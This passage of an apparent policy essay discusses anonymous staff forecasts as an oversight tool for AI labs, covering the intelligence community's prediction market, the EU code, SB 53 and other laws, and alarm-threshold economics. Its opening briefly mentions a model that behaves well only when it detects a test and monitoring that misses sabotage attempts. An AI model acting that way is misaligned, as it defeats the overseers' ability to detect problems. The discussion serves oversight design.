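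Lab staff may also be unable to perceive the hazard. A drilling crew can look at a pressure gauge, although people on the rig misread a crucial pressure test on 20 April. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test might give an engineer nothing unusual to notice. Reassuring answers from lab staff are therefore weaker evidence of safety than reassuring answers from a rig crew, and a lab should compare them with a technical test of the same safeguard. If 90% of staff trust the monitoring but it catches only 60% of sabotage attempts in a trial, the staff are unaware of how much it misses, and the board has a reason to delay the release.

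## What regulators could ask for and do with the answers

A lab's board can commission a staff poll and act on it as it sees fit, but a regulator needs legal authority to ask for the results. Somebody also has to decide in advance what should happen if the results are bad. The US intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market for about ten years. Its forecasts compared well with the agencies' written reports, but the reports hardly ever cited the forecasts.

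### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on a classified network. Analysts traded under aliases, using points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. A typical contract was a bet on whether, say, North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that the market drew about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, though only several hundred traded regularly. This market is a closer precedent for AI labs than Google's, because the traders worked with government secrets and many of the questions were about threats.

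Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested the market against 41 written reports that the agencies considered high quality. The reports made their forecasts in words, such as "moderate confidence", so the comparison took several steps:

1. The researchers turned 99 forecasts from the reports into questions and posted them on the market.
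2. Five experienced analysts who did not trade on the market read the reports and estimated the probability that each report implied.
3. The researchers compared these estimates with the market price on the same day, and both with what happened.

The market was off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports by 42. Newer information probably doesn't explain the market's lead, even though traders usually saw a question at least a month after publication. The lead was largest (17 points) on the questions posted soonest after publication and only 2 points on those posted after more than 50 days.

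The study's weak point is that it relied on five readers to turn the reports into numerical forecasts. Before opening a report, the readers gave their own forecasts, which were off by 37 points, a smaller error than that of the reports. By Brier score, the readers' own forecasts were not significantly worse than the market's. The reports may therefore have done badly partly because it is hard to extract a number from them. Traders could also choose their questions, while report writers usually could not. The market was probably at least as accurate as the reports, but the study can't show that pooling many opinions was the reason.

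Regulators can learn more from how differently people read the same report. Two or more readers estimated the implied probability for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart. Regulators face the same problem when a lab describes a danger as "low" in its risk report. A percentage from staff may be wrong, but readers don't have to guess what probability was meant.

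The market was also poorly calibrated. Of the 15 events it priced at 60–80%, only four happened. A regulator who took such prices literally would have prepared for many events that didn't happen. With a long enough record, the regulator could correct for this by treating a price of 70% as closer to 30%.

IARPA also funded a forecasting tournament from 2010 to 2015, in which people stated probabilities and an algorithm gave more weight to those with the best records. Samotin and colleagues report that its forecasts were more accurate than the market's. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes the tournament's often-cited 30% lead over intelligence analysts to the winning team's best method of combining forecasts, and calls it a misconception that the superforecasters themselves achieved it. The reported advantage over the market is a reason for a lab to prefer a poll, provided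 the organiser can track each respondent's accuracy without learning who they are.

#### Why it lost support

No office had the job of using the forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the agencies, took over the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent service was outside a research body's mandate, and funding ran out in 2020. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market.

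Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the market or the tournament. They asked how to turn such projects into permanent programmes, and sorted the answers by the obstacle they implied:

| Obstacle | Share who raised it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, such as no responsible office and no career benefit | 60% |
| Decision-makers not interested in probabilities | 56% |
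| Little knowledge of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficult to use | 8% |
| Hard to see how the forecasts came about | 8% |

The researchers found many of these people through earlier forecasting projects, and the percentages only reflect opinions about causes. But the complaints are specific enough to learn from. One official said most high-stakes decisions don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. Another said readers struggled with numbers that came without reasons. A third suspected mid-level officials were afraid of having their mistakes recorded. An analyst who never used the market had assumed the traders were bored colleagues without "an actual job".

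Most of those interviewed wanted a senior official to champion the forecasts, and 60% supported requiring analysts to cite the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents thought this would become a box-ticking exercise. An AI regulator could adopt the same rule for risk reports. If a lab estimated a 2% chance of a serious incident and its staff estimated 15%, the lab would have to include both numbers in its report and explain the difference. The explanation might be perfunctory, but the regulator would still know which estimate to ask about.

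### What the EU code allows

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale harms such models could cause. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists anonymous staff surveys as evidence of a healthy risk culture. The fourth indicator in Measure 8.3 is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know the channels for doing so and "understand the Signatory's Framework", the lab's own safety policy.

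This helps anyone proposing a staff poll, but it is only an example. A lab can meet Measure 8.3 without running a survey, and the measure doesn't require it to publish the results if it does run one. The suggested topics also have little to do with what staff expect to happen. Almost everyone on the Deepwater Horizon felt able to raise a safety concern, so a good result on this kind of survey is weak evidence that no accident is coming.

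Measure 1.1 calls for labs to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. They can take into account aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other developers. A lab could use a staff poll for its own estimate, and several labs could combine their polls.

Other measures would give the results somewhere to go:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees systemic risk (Measure 8.1). An executive who does not also run research or product development monitors how the company manages it. Either could commission a poll.
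- A lab must update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for the risk being acceptable has been "materially undermined" (Measure 7.6). A jump in staff forecasts from 15% to 60% might count, though a lab could argue that opinions alone are not enough.
- The lab must keep evidence of how it follows the code and show it to the EU's AI Office on request (Measure 10.1). If a lab cites a staff survey as evidence, the AI Office could ask for the questions and the original answers.

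The code also expects labs to keep assessing a model throughout its life, partly through what CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "light-touch evaluations". A monthly poll takes little enough effort to count as one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for labs that draws mainly on the code, has a section on risk culture where a lab could commit to a poll. The European Commission says the code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to agree on standard questions.

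Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), these rules became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will cover older ones a year later. A worrying staff forecast would be a reasonable prompt to request documents, but far too little to justify a recall.

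The AI Office may not have enough staff to follow up. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the code called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and for a channel through which whistleblowers could communicate anonymously. The office opened one in November 2025, and officials can use it to send follow-up questions to anonymous whistleblowers. An engineer could use the channel to report a broken safeguard, but it is not designed to collect forecasts, and a 40% chance of an incident is not a breach of the law that anyone could report.

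The code's promise not to retaliate has a similar limit. It protects people who give authorities information about systemic risks, if they have reasonable grounds to believe that information. An employee who answers a private organisation's poll would not clearly qualify, so a regulator that wants honest answers should either run the poll itself or formally appoint whoever does.

### California, New York and Washington

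California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, could make a lab's promise to collect staff forecasts binding, though the law doesn't mention them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A lab that wrote a quarterly poll into its framework would have to run the poll. It could remove the poll later, but would have to publish its reasons within 30 days.

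The same law requires these developers to summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally and send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The default schedule is every three months, which would suit a quarterly poll. The law exempts the summaries from public records requests, so a lab could include sensitive poll results.

SB 53 also requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what it is doing about it, and must brief its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could bring a serious concern to a board quickly. However, the channel is open only to certain staff, and a quarter without reports could mean either that nobody was worried or that nobody trusted the channel.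 A poll with a known list of invitees makes it easier to tell these two explanations apart.

From 2027 the attorney general must publish a yearly anonymized summary of the reports that such employees make to the state. This will be the closest thing in American law to a published total of staff concerns, but it will count only people alarmed enough to contact the authorities.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows SB 53 closely, gives labs 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It doesn't mention staff forecasts either, though a lab could include them in the material it submits.

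A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's October analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, partly because the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Officials with 30 days to examine a model would benefit from knowing which safety tests the lab's own staff distrust. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask labs for this.

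Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, so the regulator could ask for staff forecasts as part of an application. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could poll staff themselves and talk to the people who answered. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but its regulator could still use a poll to choose which models to evaluate.

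| Instrument | Could it require staff forecasts? | Could it receive them? | Could anyone act on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | No, but surveys count as evidence | Yes, in a model report or on request | Yes, by demanding documents or evaluating the model |
| AI Office's whistleblower tool | No | Individual reports only | Yes, if a report suggests a breach |
| SB 53 | Only if the lab commits to a poll | Yes, in its risk summaries | Mainly if the lab breaks its own framework |
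| RAISE Act | Not explicitly | Yes, if the lab includes them | Similar to SB 53 |
| US voluntary framework | No | Yes, if the lab offers them | Yes, informally, before release |
| Federal bills | Possibly, if passed | Yes, if passed | Yes, by evaluating or blocking a model |

### Board, regulator or public

The board should get the results first, because it can stop a release the same day without proving anything to a court. It can also see team-level results that are too sensitive to share elsewhere. But directors have a duty to the company and often a financial interest in it, and nobody outside the company will know if they ignore a warning.

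A regulator that receives the results in confidence has less reason to ignore them, and can compare labs. If forecasts of a serious incident rise at one lab, the cause is probably local, but a rise at five may mean the labs have found the same weakness in their models. The regulator will still know less than the board about what the numbers mean, and the intelligence market shows how easily a government can collect good forecasts and leave them unread. A named official should therefore have to reply to the results in writing, even if only to say that no action is necessary.

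Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for confidential reporting, and they suggest a staff survey as one candidate. Researchers would report how far AI influenced major decisions, such as whether to start a training run or deploy a model. They might say, for example, whether people adopted an AI's recommendations with little change and what oversight the AI had. The lab would add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve such decisions. Respondents might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. A regulator could accept staff forecasts through the same system, so it would not need a separate law or office for them.

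The regulator should get the full results, as the board does, and the public should get only a delayed industry total. The public can't inspect a lab, but publishing the total makes it harder for a board or a regulator to do nothing, because journalists and legislators can ask why there was no official response to a rise.

### Inspection, risk report or automatic trigger

Staff forecasts are most useful as a reason to inspect. An inspector can look at logs, repeat a test and interview people, which all produce evidence that doesn't depend on opinion. If the staff were wrong, the lab has lost a few days of some employees' time. The regulator can also inspect a few labs at random each year, so that a visit doesn't necessarily mean the lab's staff raised an alarm.

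The forecasts would have less effect as one input to a risk report, but they would be easier to introduce because labs already write these reports. The danger is that the lab would decide how much weight to give the forecasts. Anthropic's summary of its Opus 4.6 survey, for example, left out the five worrying answers it initially received.

An automatic trigger, which ties a set action to a set forecast, removes that discretion, and a nervous director doesn't have to argue for caution alone. But it takes effect whether staff are reacting to a broken safeguard or a frightening news story, and because everyone knows the threshold, they can try to keep the forecast from reaching it. Automatic triggers make sense for minor actions, such as repeating an oversight test or asking an outsider to examine a log. Before a major action, such as delaying a release by three months, people should find out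 why the forecast changed.

### What penalties would do to the answers

Suppose a law blocked a lab's next release whenever more than 30% of its safety staff expected a serious incident, and 70 of the lab's 200 safety staff (35%) expected one. The lab could make its systems safer. It could also persuade 11 of the 70 to change their answers, which would lower the result to 29.5%. If 15 of the 70 skipped the poll instead, the result would be 55 out of 185, or 29.7%.

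A manager could influence the answers without threatening anyone, by mentioning at a team meeting that the release, and the value of everyone's shares, depends on next week's poll. Some employees would realize this without being told. The penalty for a bad result also gives managers a reason to move doubters to other teams, or to interpret "serious" so narrowly that few incidents qualify. In each case, the lab would look safer and the regulator would lose the information the poll was meant to provide.

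Lawsuits could also discourage labs from polling their staff. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally cause to others. If a model caused such harm, a poll in which 40% of staff had expected it would be valuable evidence for the victims, so a lab's lawyers might advise against asking the question. Legislators could prevent courts from using poll results to prove fault, but this would take evidence away from people with a legitimate claim. It would be better to make the poll compulsory, so that labs couldn't avoid producing this evidence.

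Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses to NASA, which removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, so people have a reason to speak up. Separating the organisation that collects reports from the one that punishes would work equally well for a poll of AI lab staff, although the poll would collect forecasts rather than accounts of past events.

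An AI regulator could apply the same principle by punishing interference and never pessimism. A lab would pay a fine for failing to hold the poll, giving the organiser an incomplete staff list or pressing people to answer in a certain way. It would pay nothing for a bad result. Some further rules would make interference harder:

- An independent operator chooses whom to invite, contacts them directly and keeps the original answers. The lab pays a fixed fee through the regulator, so it can't reward a friendly operator with more work.
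- The wording and the definition of a serious incident stay fixed for at least two years, so a lab can't replace a question because it dislikes the answer.
- If fewer people answer than last quarter, the operator also calculates the result as if all the missing people had said yes. In the example above, counting the 15 who skipped the poll in this way brings the figure back to 35%.

The last rule could be unfair to a lab whose staff were on holiday, so the operator should contact a random sample of the people who did not take part before telling the regulator that something is wrong.

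None of this prevents quiet persuasion, because employees will still know what their employer hopes to hear. The best protection is to keep the consequences of a bad result modest. Few managers would risk a fine for interference to avoid a week of inspection, but some might to save a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much an alarm should change

The case for modest consequences doesn't depend only on honesty. As in the example of the 1,000 rigs, most alarms would be false even if everyone answered truthfully. Imagine that serious incidents occur in 5% of quarters at a lab. An alarm sounds when the staff forecast passes a fixed level, which happens before 60% of the incidents and in 10% of the quarters without one. In 1,000 quarters, the results would be:

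| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No serious incident | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The probability of an incident is 30 / 125 = 24% after an alarm, almost five times the usual 5%, and 20 / 875 ≈ 2.3% without one. An alarm is therefore very informative, although about three out of four are false.

Whether to act depends on what each action costs. Suppose a serious incident would do $200 million of damage. An inspection costs $5 million and prevents half of the incidents that would otherwise occur, while halting the lab's work for the quarter costs $100 million and prevents all of them:

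| Situation | Chance of an incident | Expected saving from an inspection ($5 million) | Expected saving from a halt ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 2.3% | $2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Alarm | 24% | $24 million | $48 million |

After an alarm, the inspection is worth almost five times its cost, but the halt is worth less than half its cost. Neither is worth its cost without an alarm.

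An inspection can also justify a halt later. Say the inspectors find a serious fault in 80% of the cases where an incident is coming and mistakenly report one in 10% of the others. If they report a fault after an alarm, the chance of an incident rises to:

0.24 × 0.8 / (0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.1) ≈ 72%

A halt would now save about $143 million in expectation, which is more than it would cost. Regulators can use the staff forecast to decide where to send inspectors, even if it isn't strong enough to justify stopping the lab's work.

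These conclusions change if the possible damage is much greater. With the same costs, a halt based on the alarm alone would be worthwhile for any incident that could cause more than about $420 million in damage. A regulator worried about a catastrophe should therefore ask about the worst incidents separately, rather than use one alarm for everything from a deleted database to a stolen model.

Choosing the alarm level also involves a trade-off. At a lower level, the alarm might catch 90% of incidents but also sound in 40% of quiet quarters, so an alarm would mean only an 11% chance of an incident. At the original level, a regulator responsible for six labs would get about three alarms a year, a manageable number to inspect, but would miss an incident roughly every two years.

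#### How little data there would be

The rates of 60% and 10% are invented, and a real regulator would have to estimate them. At a rate of 5% per quarter, one lab would have a serious incident once every five years on average. There is a 36% chance that it would have none in five years, and the regulator would then have no evidence of how often an alarm comes before an incident.

Six labs together provide 24 quarters of data a year, but it would take more than eight years to observe ten incidents. If six of the ten came after an alarm, the true share of incidents preceded by an alarm could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. By then the models, the safeguards and most of the staff would have changed, so the early results might no longer apply.

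If the other rates stay the same, that range puts the chance of an incident after an alarm between 12% and 32%. At either end, a regulator would inspect the lab but not halt its work. At 12%, an inspection would save about $12 million and cost $5 million. At 32%, a halt would save about $63 million but cost $100 million. A regulator could therefore start inspecting in response to staff forecasts before it knew how accurate they were.
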